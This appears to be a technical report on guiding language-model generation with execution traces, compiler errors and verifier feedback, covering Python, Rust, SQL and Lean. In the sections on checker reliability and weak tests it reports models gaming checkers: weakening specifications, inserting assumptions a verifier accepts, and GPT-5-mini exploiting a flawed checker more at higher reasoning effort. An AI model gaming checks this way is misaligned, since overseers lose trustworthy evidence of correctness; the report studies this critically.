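# Using execution and checker feedback to guide generation: from code to database queries, formal proofs and simulation

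## How running or checking a draft can guide a language model

Execution and checker feedback is information that an outside program produces about something a language model has written or is still writing. A Python interpreter runs a function and returns a value or an error. A compiler lists the places where a program breaks the rules of its language, a database returns a table, and a proof assistant shows which statements still need a proof. Human programmers routinely work with such output, and systems built around language models use it to choose between finished programs, to correct them, to train the model, and in some cases to steer the model while it is still writing a program. It is less clear whether such steering also works for database queries, formal proofs and engineering designs, and which properties of code it relies on.

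### Code learned as text

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. Given the task and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, stopping when it picks a special end token. This loop doesn't run the code it produces. In its basic form, it also doesn't revise earlier tokens, so a mistake on line 3 becomes part of the text the model uses to predict line 4.

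Models have mostly learned code in the same way, by predicting the next piece of a file. Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025), in *CWM*, argued that this teaches a model what code looks like and not what it does when it runs. The gap is easy to see in a small task, which Lavon, Katz and Wolf (2025), in *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation*, used as an illustration: return the first character of a string that occurs only once, or `None` if there is no such character. Suppose three tests come with it. The string "abc" should give "a", "ababc" should give "c", and "abcabc" should give `None`. A model might write this:

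```python
def first_unique(s):
    seen = set()
    for ch in s:
        if ch not in seen:
            return ch
        seen.add(ch)
    return None
```

`seen` is empty on the first pass through the loop, so the function returns the first character of any string. It passes the test on "abc" and fails the other two. Every line is ordinary Python, and the function probably looks plausible because removing `not` would make it a standard, correct way to find the first character that *does* repeat.

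Newer models are also trained on how programs behave when run. Meta's team trained its model on execution traces, step-by-step records of the lines a program ran and the values its variables took, and many developers now reward models during training for writing programs that pass tests. This should make such mistakes rarer, but a model can still wrongly predict what a program will do. Running the program shows what it does on the inputs someone tries.

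### Checkers and signals in four settings

An *artefact* is whatever the model is asked to write. A *draft* is an unfinished artefact, and a *prefix* is a draft written from left to right. A *checker* is any outside program that runs or examines an artefact and reports on it. Its report, the *signal*, may be a bare verdict, an error message, a trace, a table or a set of physical measurements. Anthropic's *best practices*, a guide to its coding agent, also counts a browser screenshot that the model can compare with a design. A *reference for correctness* is whatever determines what the artefact should do, such as the three tests above.

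For ordinary code, the checker is an interpreter or a compiler. An interpreter runs the program and shows what it does on particular inputs. A compiler for a strict language such as Rust can reject a program before it runs, with a message identifying the error and its line.

SQL is the standard language for querying a database, which is a set of linked tables. The model receives a question in plain language and a description of the tables, and writes a query that the database can run. Execution results can be used while the model is still writing, to reject invalid unfinished queries, a technique that *COAL-SQL* (2026) lists among earlier work. They can also be used afterward, as in *ZAS-SQL* (2026), which groups finished candidate queries by the table they return.

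Software can check each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, either accepts a proof or returns errors and the goals still open. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), the model calls Lean as a tool while reasoning. Program verifiers check software in a similar way. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* that a verifier takes a program and a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and turns them into *proof obligations*, logical statements that must all hold.

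In simulation, the model writes a description, often as code, of a design such as a circuit, a mechanical part or a medical implant. A simulator then computes voltages, stresses or other physical quantities. The standard for correctness is whether these results meet the design requirements, such as a maximum stress.

### Five ways a signal can enter generation

The simplest way to use a signal is to apply it after the model has finished writing. The system samples many candidates, runs each on the tests and discards those that fail. It would discard the function above, which returns "a" for "ababc". AlphaCode, the system in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), filtered its samples this way, using the example tests from each problem statement. Filtering doesn't improve any candidate, so if the model has written no correct function, the system has none to return.

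Voting needs inputs but not the right answers for them, which is the setting *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) assumes. The system runs all the candidates on the same inputs and picks a program from the largest group that gives the same results. Suppose there are ten candidates and three inputs: "ababc", "aabb" and the empty string. Six candidates return "c", `None` and `None`. Three return "a", "a" and `None`, like the function above, and one crashes on the empty string. The system picks one of the six.

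The vote also depends on how candidates are grouped. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) record the type of a crash as a behaviour, so a candidate that crashes on one input still gets credit for its results on the others. Two reasonable programs may also differ on an edge case. For example, one may return `None` for the empty string while the other returns the empty string. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* handles this by comparing outputs input by input and choosing the candidate that agrees most often with the others. No grouping rule helps if seven of the ten candidates contain the misplaced `not`, because the majority is then wrong.

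A signal can also act earlier, by changing token probabilities. The bluntest form is *constrained decoding*, which blocks any token that would leave a draft with no valid ending, such as a closing bracket with no opening one. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, object that the model gets no explanation for the block and cannot go back to repair an earlier line.

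A gentler form is *classifier-free guidance*, which *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) brought to language models. The system asks the model for its next-token probabilities twice, with and without some extra text, and exaggerates the difference. If the extra text is a signal from a checker, the score of a token *w* is

$$\log p_{\text{guided}}(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{draft}) + \gamma\,[\log p(w \mid \text{draft, signal}) - \log p(w \mid \text{draft})]$$

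and the system then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The number γ sets the strength. Suppose the model has written the function as far as `if` and is choosing between `ch`, which leads to the faulty `ch not in seen`, and `s`, which leads to the correct `s.count(ch) == 1`. Without a signal it gives `s` a probability of 40%. The system runs both continuations on "ababc" and puts the traces in the prompt, and the figure rises to 70%. With γ = 0 the signal has no effect and `s` stays at 40%; with γ = 1 it gets the 70%; with γ = 3 it gets about 97%. (The percentages are invented, the arithmetic is not.) Both forms require access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not offer.

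Coding agents today ordinarily work by prompting the model for a revision, which requires no such access. The system adds the signal to the conversation as text and asks for a better version. In the example, the text might be "`first_unique("ababc")` returned 'a', expected 'c'". *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) is an early paper on this approach. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) distinguishes signals available after a run, such as that failed comparison, from intermediate states during it. Here an intermediate state would be more useful, because a trace shows the function returning on the first pass through the loop, with `seen` still empty. Revision usually starts from a finished program, but Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues send the model compiler errors about Rust programs that it has not finished writing.

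Rewarding the model in training may improve the functions it writes later, but it does not change the current one. The model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual reward is one for passing every test and zero otherwise. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) notes that this gives code that does not parse the same score as code that runs but fails. If the reward were the share of tests passed, the function above would score one third. The choice of reward matters because a common training method compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem. When all of them receive the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of errors in automatic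 rewards.

Working systems combine these methods. The system in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) generates up to 200 candidates per round, discards the invalid ones, groups the rest by similarity, and submits at most ten representatives. It then adds the evaluator's feedback to the prompt for the next round.

### Six conditions for guidance to carry over

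Lavon and colleagues' method runs likely continuations of a Python function and uses the traces to guide each new line. In one sentence at the end of their paper, they suggested that the principle could help wherever generation benefits from contact with an external system, "such as database querying, formal verification, or simulation-based generation", but they did not test it in any of these areas.

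Two published lists are relevant to what such a transfer would require. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, names five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the results of checks correlate closely with quality, and solutions are easy to rank. Andrej Karpathy, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), asks for an environment that is resettable, efficient and rewardable. Both lists concern training, where a score for the finished attempt is enough. Guidance during writing also depends on what a checker can do with an unfinished draft and how the model uses the result. The six conditions below are this report's own way of organising the evidence, not an established test.

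1. A checker can run or examine a draft. Most compilers take whole programs, so something must first close the open brackets and fill the gaps. Even a draft that runs can mislead. Stop the example after `seen = set()` and Python returns `None` for every string: two tests fail, and the test on "abcabc" passes by accident. Neither outcome means anything yet. Once the model has written `return ch` the failure on "ababc" is final, since no further line in the function can undo it. Two terms from Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues capture the difference. A *complete* prefix check never rejects a draft that could still have a valid ending, and a *sound* one never accepts a draft that has none. A check that accepts everything is complete, and useless.

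2. A reference for correctness exists while the model is writing. Tests in the prompt qualify. Hidden tests that someone uses later for grading do not, and neither does the *gold query* in an SQL benchmark, the query a human annotator wrote as the right answer. The reference can itself be wrong. One of the tests printed in Lavon and colleagues' illustration expects "c" for the string "aabc", although "b" is the first character that occurs once, so a correct function would fail it. Formal specifications are open to the same trouble. In the words of the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a verifier checks "the specification it is given, not the task that was intended".

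3. The signal contains more than pass or fail, and identifies a place in the artefact. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), on finding statements that stay true through every pass of a loop, calls a yes-or-no reply a weak signal, because the model learns that its proposal is wrong but not why. Ma and colleagues use a verifier's list of unproved obligations instead, with the kind and location of each. That is more than Wei's ranking of solutions. A score of one third puts the faulty function above a worse one without showing that the trouble is in the `if` line.

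4. Checks are cheap and repeatable. Guidance during writing multiplies them. Suppose a system tries three continuations after every line and runs each on three tests. An eight-line function then takes 72 runs, which is nothing for a few lines of Python and three days for a simulation that lasts an hour. Some searches with numerical solvers have to make do with very few calls; in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) one comparison allows each search method twelve. Repeatable means that the same draft gets the same answer and that each run starts from the same state. A query that deletes rows breaks this unless someone restores the database.

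5. The checker's approval is hard to earn with a wrong artefact. A function that merely looks up "abc", "ababc" and "abcabc" in a table of stored answers passes all three tests. Gupta and Joshi warn that a verifier "is not an oracle", and proof checkers are no exception: Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem someone had in mind. Ma and colleagues describe how a model in training can collect its reward by weakening the specification or by inserting an assumption that the verifier simply accepts. The danger grows with the amount of search. Ten samples are unlikely to include the lookup table, but training can find it and then reinforce it.

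6. The model can read the signal and acts on it. Supplying a signal does not guarantee this, and *Feedback Friction* (2025) takes its title from models' resistance to outside corrections. A failed attempt left in the prompt is also text that a model can copy, which is the problem *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines in small models. Much depends on choices the engineer makes, often without stating them. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, single out how many steps of a trace to show and how many attempts to show together. For `first_unique` one step is enough. A longer program may go wrong hundreds of steps before the error becomes visible, and then a short extract can leave out the cause while the full trace buries it.

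## Python: execution traces that guide each line

A half-written function usually does nothing useful when run, so it is hard to get feedback from it. Lavon and colleagues therefore had the model guess how the function might continue, and ran the guesses. They called this method Execution-Guided Classifier-Free Guidance.

### From a draft to a set of traces

Take `first_unique` again, the function that should return the first character occurring only once. Suppose the model has written this much:

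```python
def first_unique(s):
    seen = set()
    for ch in s:
```

The system asks the model for three continuations of a fixed length, say two lines, and might get these:

```python
# continuation A
        if ch not in seen:
            return ch

# continuation B
        if s.count(ch) == 1:
            return ch

# continuation C
        seen.add(ch)
        if s.count(ch) > 1:
```

Python can parse the draft with A or B attached. The parser rejects C because it ends on an `if` with nothing under it. The system then adds `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing, and the draft with C attached now parses. If C had stopped inside an open bracket, `pass` would not have helped. In that case the system deletes the last line and parses what remains, repeating this until it has something that runs. It also removes duplicates.

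Each of the three surviving versions then runs on each of the three tests, for nine runs in total. The traces record executed lines, variable values, types, function calls, return values and errors. On "ababc", version A returns "a" on the first pass. B skips four characters and returns "c". C goes through the whole string and returns `None`.

The system inserts the nine traces into the prompt, ahead of the draft, with a note that the continuations are plausible and may be incomplete. It doesn't label the traces as passing or failing. The prompt already contains the tests and their expected outputs, and the model has to compare the traces with them itself. The model then writes the next line token by token with the traces still in the prompt, and the line doesn't have to match A, B or C. At the end of the line, the system discards the traces and samples three new continuations from the longer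 draft.

C returns `None` only because it stops early, like the unfinished draft in the earlier example. The method relies on the model to discount such results, and also tries to reduce their number. One of its two prompt templates asks the model to use as many lines as possible and to avoid list comprehensions, lambda functions and dense one-liners, so that unfinished functions remain valid Python. A good programmer might well solve the whole task with `return next((c for c in s if s.count(c) == 1), None)`, which can't be run when only half written. Unfinished drafts can therefore be run partly because Python checks very little before it starts running, and partly because the prompt imposes a suitable writing style.

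The loop only adds lines, so it cannot repair a `return ch` under the wrong condition. The system can only start writing the function again with different settings. It does this a lot, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing how often.

### How strongly the traces act

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance for image generators in 2022. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied it to text, using the prompt as the extra information, and reported gains for GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models in question answering, reasoning, translation and code. They keep that information fixed throughout generation, while Lavon and colleagues replace it after every line.

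The formula is the one given earlier, with the traces as the signal. Without the logarithms it is easier to see what it does:

$$p_{\text{guided}}(w) \;\propto\; p(w \mid \text{draft}) \left( \frac{p(w \mid \text{draft, traces})}{p(w \mid \text{draft})} \right)^{\gamma}$$

The fraction measures how much the traces raise or lower a token's probability. In the earlier example, they raised `s` from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowered `ch` from 0.6 to 0.3. At γ = 3, the score of `s` is 0.4 × (0.7/0.4)³ ≈ 2.14, and the score of `ch` is 0.6 × (0.3/0.6)³ = 0.075. Dividing each score by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.97 for `s` and 0.03 for `ch`.

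In this example the extra strength changes nothing, because the system always takes the most probable token and `s` is already the most probable at 0.7. High strength matters when the traces make the right token more probable but not the most probable. If they had raised `s` only from 0.2 to 0.4, the system would still choose `ch` at γ = 1, but at γ = 3 it would choose `s`, whose probability would reach 0.83. The same amplification means that a misleading trace can put a very improbable token into the program. If a token's probability rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, the formula at γ = 3 multiplies the original probability by 1,000, which is enough to overtake a token that stays at 0.9.

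Sanchez and colleagues saw signs of both effects on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. Mild guidance improved results, but strengths above about 1.5 made them worse, and the benefit shrank when the model had many attempts at each task. Lavon and colleagues try guidance strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3 in turn and keep whatever works.

Guidance takes more compute because it requires a second prediction for every token, and Lavon and colleagues had to pick a cloud provider that exposes token probabilities. These requirements may partly explain why language-model systems rarely use the technique, as *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) observes.

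### Higher scores, from up to 192 attempts

The main experiments used the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. MBPP consists of 500 short Python tasks with a few tests each. MBPP-ET and HumanEval-ET add more and harder tests to the tasks in MBPP and HumanEval, and CodeContests contains programming competition problems. The strongest competing methods that Lavon and colleagues ran on the same model were MapCoder, which divides planning, writing and repair among several prompts, and LPW, which plans first and then revises the program using runtime feedback.

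| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 alone | With trace guidance | Best rival on the same model | Do the guiding tests also decide the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 82.8% | 96.6% | 87.2% (MapCoder) | Yes |
| MBPP-ET | 64.8% | 73.0% | 69.6% (MapCoder) | Apparently not |
| HumanEval | 82.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% (MapCoder) | Not stated |
| HumanEval-ET | 79.2% | 87.2% | 84.7% (LPW) | Apparently not |
| CodeContests | 41.8% | 58.2% | 50.3% (MapCoder) | Not stated |

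Newer models have since scored higher. In *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026), Grok-4.1-Fast solved 79.4% of 165 CodeContests problems from a plain prompt, without feedback. But the source of the 2025 gain over the unguided model still matters.

Much of the gain could have come from repeated attempts. For each task, the system can try 192 combinations of six sampling temperatures, four continuation lengths, four guidance strengths and two prompt templates. It returns the first program that passes every test. On MBPP, the same tests appear in the prompt, produce the traces and determine the score. The 96.6% is therefore the share of tasks for which at least one of up to 192 attempts passed the grading tests. The unguided 82.8% comes from ordinary prompting, with no comparable search.

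Not all the 192 attempts are different. At γ = 0 the traces have no influence, so the 48 combinations with that strength should yield only two distinct programs, one for each template. Guidance can ruin a program that the model would have written correctly by itself, but the score will rarely show this because the search also includes these unguided answers.

No baseline had an equal number of attempts. A matched baseline would sample 192 programs from DeepSeek-V3 without traces, run them on the same tests and count the tasks with at least one success. A model that solves a task once in a hundred independent tries has about an 85% chance of solving it within 192. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of extra attempts on 282 CodeContests problems. Meta's CWM solved 49.0% of them with one attempt and 67.9% with ten, where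 one success was enough. Qwen3-32B went from 44.7% to 66.0%. Both gains are larger than the 16 points that trace guidance added to DeepSeek-V3 on CodeContests. The models differ and the problem sets only overlap, so this does not show that guidance was useless there, but it does show that ten unguided attempts can solve many more problems than one.

How to interpret the 58.2% score on CodeContests also depends on which tests ended the search. Each problem has a few public tests, which contestants may see, and a larger hidden set. If the system stopped at the first program that passed the public tests, 58.2% is a fair score for a single submission. If it stopped only when a program passed the hidden tests, the score should be compared with the ten-attempt figures. Lavon and colleagues define a single set of tests, used both in the prompt and to judge success, but do not state which set they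 used on CodeContests or HumanEval.

DeepSeek-V3 with trace guidance took 271 seconds per MBPP task on average, compared with 284 for MapCoder, 842 for a debugging method called MGDebugger and 88 for LPW. These are waiting times with all settings running in parallel, and the system cancels the remaining runs once one succeeds. They don't measure the total cost, because a user pays for every run that has started. At the 72 executions per setting counted earlier for an eight-line function, a task that fails under all 144 guided settings uses about 10,000 executions. These take little compute in Python, and the model calls cost more.

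### What each part contributes

Lavon and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a much smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Version | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.2% | 59.8% |
| Minimal traces | 76.4% | 51.2% |
| Strength fixed at 1 | 75.2% | 48.2% |
| One continuation instead of several | 58.2% | 43.6% |
| Model alone | 49.4% | 42.6% |

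The minimal traces contain only the final values and types of the variables. Removing the intermediate steps lowers the score by 6.8 points on MBPP and 8.6 on MBPP-ET. This is the cleanest comparison in the table, since the number of attempts should be the same in both versions, and it is decent evidence that a detailed signal helps more than a summary. In `first_unique`, the final values would show that `ch` was "a" and `seen` was empty, while the full trace would also list the lines that led there.

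At a guidance strength of 1, the model reads the traces in its prompt, but their effect isn't amplified. This can be done even with a commercial model that hides its probabilities. It retains 25.8 of the 33.8 points that the full method adds on MBPP, but only 5.6 of 17.2 on MBPP-ET. Weaker guidance may not explain all of the loss, because fixing the strength also removes three quarters of the settings, including the unguided attempts that the full method makes first. Programs from the unguided model hold up rather well on the harder MBPP-ET tests, so their absence could account for some of the loss.

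The largest drop comes from running one continuation instead of several, which leaves the method only one point above the model alone on MBPP-ET. With several traces, the model can compare `ch not in seen` with `s.count(ch) == 1` on the same input, whereas one trace shows only what one possible continuation does. This comparison requires drafts that can be run, and runs that take little time or compute. A setting that allows only one run per step would lose most of the benefit seen here.

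The experiments also lack a control that gives the model the continuations without their traces. The prompt contains both, and seeing three alternative ways to proceed might help a model even if nobody ran them. This control would have separated the value of execution from the value of thinking ahead. The minimal-trace version comes closest, but it still includes the results of running the code.

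### Programs that pass weak tests

Guided DeepSeek-V3 scores about 24 points lower on MBPP-ET than on MBPP, which has the same tasks but less demanding tests. Lavon and colleagues describe the extended tests as a check on whether solutions generalise. That description makes sense only if the search did not use those tests.

Guidance raised the number of tasks DeepSeek-V3 solved on MBPP from 414 to 483, a gain of 69. On MBPP-ET, which has harder tests, the number rose from 324 to 365, a gain of 41, or roughly 40% smaller. The small model's gain fell by about half, from 169 tasks on MBPP to 86 on MBPP-ET. Without guidance, the small model kept more of its successes, solving 86% as many tasks on MBPP-ET as on MBPP. A search that continues until a program passes the tests will find some correct programs and some with errors the tests miss.

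MGDebugger, which repairs finished programs after failed tests, saw its gain shrink more between MBPP and MBPP-ET than trace guidance did. With the small model, it gained 105 tasks on MBPP but only 10 on MBPP-ET. MapCoder's gain with DeepSeek-V3 was smaller but did not shrink, at 22 tasks on MBPP and 24 on MBPP-ET.

Tests can be wrong as well as weak. Lavon and colleagues examined the 17 MBPP tasks that DeepSeek-V3 failed with guidance and found that nine had invalid tests and that the generated code for those nine was correct. They did not examine the 483 successes in the same way, so some incorrect programs may have passed because their tests were also invalid.

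More computation does not stop models from exploiting a flawed checker, and can make them do it more often. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but used a checker that also accepted a list of the labels. GPT-5-mini exploited this flaw 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium effort and 84 times at high effort.

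### Coding without expected outputs

Lavon and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tests, and that real projects often lack good ones. A model can usually invent test inputs easily, such as a string for `first_unique`, but it is harder to know what the function should return for them. CodeSIM, a 2025 system in which a model traces its own programs without running them, scored 9.3 points lower with added tests whose expected outputs the model had predicted.

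Lee and Huang's system, SolidCoder, checks properties instead of exact answers. For `first_unique`, one property is that any character it returns must occur exactly once in the input. The faulty version returns "a" for "ababc", where "a" occurs twice, so it fails the check, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer, "c". The check is weaker than a test against the exact answer, because a function that returned the *last* unique character would always pass it.

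SolidCoder first asks the model for inputs that might break a naive solution, then for a plan and a program. The model writes a script that runs the program on a difficult input and asserts some property of the result. If the assertion fails, the model repairs the program, and the system keeps the failed test and reruns it after later changes. With GPT-4o, SolidCoder solved 77.0% of the CodeContests problems, compared with 72.7% for CodeSIM. SolidCoder also uses the sample tests in the problem statement before it accepts a program, so its generated tests only supplement the supplied ones.

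Removing the property checks, so that only crashes counted as failures, lowered the score to 65.4%. Removing the initial search for difficult inputs lowered it to 53.3%. Execution is evidently of limited use without well-chosen inputs and properties to check. However, the same model writes the program and the properties, so both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. SolidCoder also used about 50% more tokens than CodeSIM, and Lee and Huang didn't compare them at equal token use, so extra computation may explain some of the gain, as with the 192 attempts.

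*You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (Silva and Perera, 2026) removes both the public tests and the interpreter. Its system, DryRUN, has a model plan a solution, revise the plan twice, write the program, invent an input and predict step by step what the program will do with it. On 80 recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench, DryRUN with GPT-5-mini solved 67.5%, compared with 64.2% for CodeSIM, which had the public tests and could run them. With Gemini 3 Flash, DryRUN solved 69.6% and CodeSIM 74.6%. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

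On the 37 hard problems, most of the improvement came from planning, and imagined execution added little. GPT-5-mini solved 27.9% of them directly, 43.2% with a plan and 48.6% after two revisions of the plan. Two rounds of imagined execution raised this to 49.5%, or one additional success in 111 attempts (three runs of 37 problems). A final round of polishing added more. These results give little support to the idea that imagined execution can replace real execution.

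Silva and Perera's better argument is that weak tests can make a system stop too early. CodeSIM accepts a program as soon as it passes the public tests, and on the hard problems it produced more programs that passed those tests but failed the hidden ones than any other method they tried. DryRUN never gets a passing test result as a signal to stop, so it keeps revising.

### Real and imagined execution

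Lee and Huang tested whether a model can predict a program's behaviour well enough to replace running it. When they replaced the runs in SolidCoder with traces that the model wrote itself, the score on CodeContests fell from 77.0% to 69.1%, or about 13 problems out of 165. In one example, the model traced a program meant to rotate a list, concluded that the output was correct and approved it. The program actually returned `[3,1,2]` instead of `[2,3,1]`. SolidCoder also has the model write a trace before the real run, and removing that step lowered the score even more, by 13 percentage points. Imagined traces therefore seem useful as a quick first review, as long as the program is then run.

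Silva and Perera found that models lost track of large inputs and of arithmetic with big numbers, where their errors were worst. When the prompt already said that a test had failed, a model sometimes skipped the trace and declared the program wrong, which was correct but unhelpful. When GPT-5-mini could choose its own input, it picked one small enough to follow. This keeps traces tidy but will miss bugs that appear only with large inputs.

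Training models on whether their code passes or fails does little to help them track a program's variables. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CODERL+*, asked models for the final value of each variable in a program and found that this training improved their answers by only about 4%. In one simple loop, models lost track of the variables both with and without it. Training models to predict the final values in their own failed programs worked better and also improved the code they wrote.

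Maimon and colleagues trained models to simulate program execution, first on explanations of real traces and then with rewards for correct predictions. CWM's accuracy in predicting the output of its own CodeContests programs rose from 57.7% to 80.2%. The trained model then revised its programs using either its own predictions or real execution results as feedback. It solved 63.2% of the problems with predictions and 65.3% with real results, compared with 60.8% for a version trained to solve problems and given no feedback. On this evidence, predicted feedback gives roughly half the benefit of real feedback when the model has had extensive training in simulating execution.

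Without that training, the same procedure lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 10.6 points on the CodeContests problems and 20.1 points on problems from LiveCodeBench. Feedback has to be accurate and the model has to act on it, but Maimon and colleagues found that the untrained models mispredicted outputs and ignored the feedback.

For short Python functions, there is little reason to accept the loss from predicting results, because running the code takes almost no time. Maimon and colleagues consider other cases, such as code with awkward dependencies, fragments that will not run, and machine-learning tasks where one execution can take nine hours. Prediction is more attractive when checks are slow or difficult to run, but models have often seen the fewest results to learn from in those cases.

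### Coding agents, and tests beyond Python

Lee and Huang note that coding agents can now run code and read the error messages, but they use the results to revise what they have written rather than to guide each line as they write it. This feedback arrives later than line-by-line guidance would, after the agent has written a whole function or edited several files. However, the agent can go back and change any line, and it can choose what to run.

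In *Execution-guided within-prompt search for programming-by-example* (2025), the model proposes lines of Python, and the system runs each one and writes its results on the given examples beside it. The model then reads the annotated lines and proposes more. This method still executes small pieces of code early but doesn't manipulate probabilities. DeepSeek-Coder's results at a strength of 1 suggest that such a simplification keeps much of the benefit, at least on easy tests.

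The conference version of Lavon and colleagues' paper adds data science tasks from the DS-1000 benchmark. These tasks involve tables and numerical arrays rather than string puzzles, but the programs are still Python and the checker is still an interpreter. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the method on database queries, formal proofs or simulated designs.

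## Rust: compiler errors on unfinished programs

Rust, a language designed for fast and memory-safe software, is much stricter than Python because its compiler checks types and memory use before a program runs. The compiler can give this feedback without tests, but it needs a complete program, because a file that stops mid-line mainly produces errors about the missing code.

In July 2026, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues published a way around this, which they call *generative compilation*. Their system fills in the end of a draft, sends the result to the ordinary Rust compiler, and returns any real error to the model before the model finishes the file.

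### From half a line to a compiler error

Their main example involves *borrowing*. A Rust program can refer to a value without owning it, and the compiler makes sure that nothing changes the value while a read-only reference to it is still in use. The following draft is adapted from theirs. The function should remove an eight-byte header from a message and note whether the message is urgent:

```rust
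fn summarise(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let header = &msg[..8];
    msg.drain(..8);
    let urgent = header.
```

`header` is a reference to the first eight bytes of `msg`, not a copy of them. Line 3 deletes those bytes, so line 4 would read whatever text had moved into their place. Once the model has written the final dot, no continuation can make this function compile.

A program called a *sealor* now turns the draft into a complete function:

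```rust
fn summarise(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let header = &msg[..8];
    msg.drain(..8);
    &header;
    hole()
}
```

The sealor drops `let urgent =` because there is no value to store yet. It replaces the unfinished `header.` with a plain reference to `header`, which keeps the only fact that matters, that line 4 uses it. `hole()` stands for a value of whatever type the context requires, here the text the function must return.

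The compiler rejects the sealed function because line 3 changes `msg` while `header` still refers to it. The system then maps the positions in the error message back to the original draft, so the model never reads the filler. It adds the draft and the error to the prompt and tells the model to start again. This time the model can write line 2 differently:

```rust
    let header = msg[..8].to_string();
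```

`to_string()` makes an independent copy, and line 3 can safely delete the original.

The filler must not cause errors of its own. `hole()` avoids this because its declaration lets the compiler choose the return type. If a draft stops in the middle of a function call, the sealor first queries the compiler for the number of arguments and then supplies a `hole()` for each missing one. Loops need a different filler. Suppose a loop body gives away a variable's value and is going to replace it on its last line. While that line is missing, the compiler would object that the second pass has no value to use. The sealor therefore ends the body with a deliberate crash, which rules out a second pass. None of this code ever runs. (Lean has a placeholder of its own for the missing parts of a proof.)

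This takes more care than adding `pass` to a Python draft, but the sealor is only about 5,000 lines long and reuses more than 600,000 lines of compiler code.

### Errors that later code could cure

A complete check raises no false alarms, and a sound one misses no dead ends. More exactly, let *L* be the set of valid programs, *c* the draft, and *w* any text that might follow it. A check is complete if

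$$\exists w:\; c\,w \in L \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the check accepts } c$$

and sound if

$$\text{the check accepts } c \;\Rightarrow\; \exists w:\; c\,w \in L.$$

For languages with rules as rich as Rust's, no algorithm can reject every draft that can't be completed into a valid program while keeping every draft that can. A designer therefore has to decide whether it does more harm to reject a draft that could have been completed or to keep one that couldn't.

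For feedback, a false alarm is worse than a missed error, because the model would throw away a good draft and try to repair an error that does not exist. A missed error only wastes some text, since a later check or the final compilation will catch it and the model can still rewrite any line. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore aim for completeness everywhere and for soundness only where it is easy to achieve. For example, their sealor waits until a method name is finished before checking it, rather than checking whether a half-written name can still become a real one.

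Completeness is difficult because later Rust code can settle questions that earlier code leaves open. Here is the faulty `first_unique` from the earlier sections, translated into Rust:

```rust
fn first_unique(s: &str) -> Option<char> {
    let mut seen = HashSet::new();
    for ch in s.chars() {
        if !seen.contains(&ch) {
            return Some(ch);
        }
        seen.insert(ch);
    }
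    None
}
```

If the model has written only the first two lines, the compiler reports that it cannot infer the type of the items in `seen`. Line 7 inserts a character, which determines the type. The compiler also reports an error when a function calls another that belongs further down the file and has not been written yet. The system suppresses such errors while the model is writing and restores them once the file is complete.

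This delays some error reports, because a call to a function that the model has invented looks the same as a call to one it is about to write. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that their system reported a quarter of errors at least 25 lines after the source. About 90% of these involved a name, import, method or function that the compiler could not find.

They proved in Lean that their approach is complete for Featherweight Rust, a small model of the language, and that it is also sound whenever a draft stops at the end of a statement. For full Rust, they give only an informal argument, feature by feature. The theorems cover only the verdict. They observed, but did not prove, that the error message, which the model uses to make its repair, describes a real defect in the draft.

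In *Trellis*, Du, Ou and colleagues (2026) instead modified two existing compilers, Clang for C and C++ and tsc for TypeScript, to read a program as it arrives and report an error only when no further text could remove it. (They call such error reports "sound", although the property is completeness in the sense used here.) In tests on real repositories, the modified tsc wrongly rejected 2 of 2,565 files, both because TypeScript lets a later declaration add members to an earlier class.

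Trellis works inside a coding agent, where the fix for an error may be in a different file. An agent might first change a call to use a new function, then add that function several steps later. Requiring every edit to compile would block this sensible order of work, so Trellis allows some errors that look like part of a larger change.

### Blocking tokens without an explanation

Constrained decoding also checks drafts, but it uses the checks to choose each token. When the checker rejects a proposed token, the system sets that token's probability to zero and draws another. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that commercial and open-source tools use the technique widely because it is simple, mostly for output with a fixed structure.

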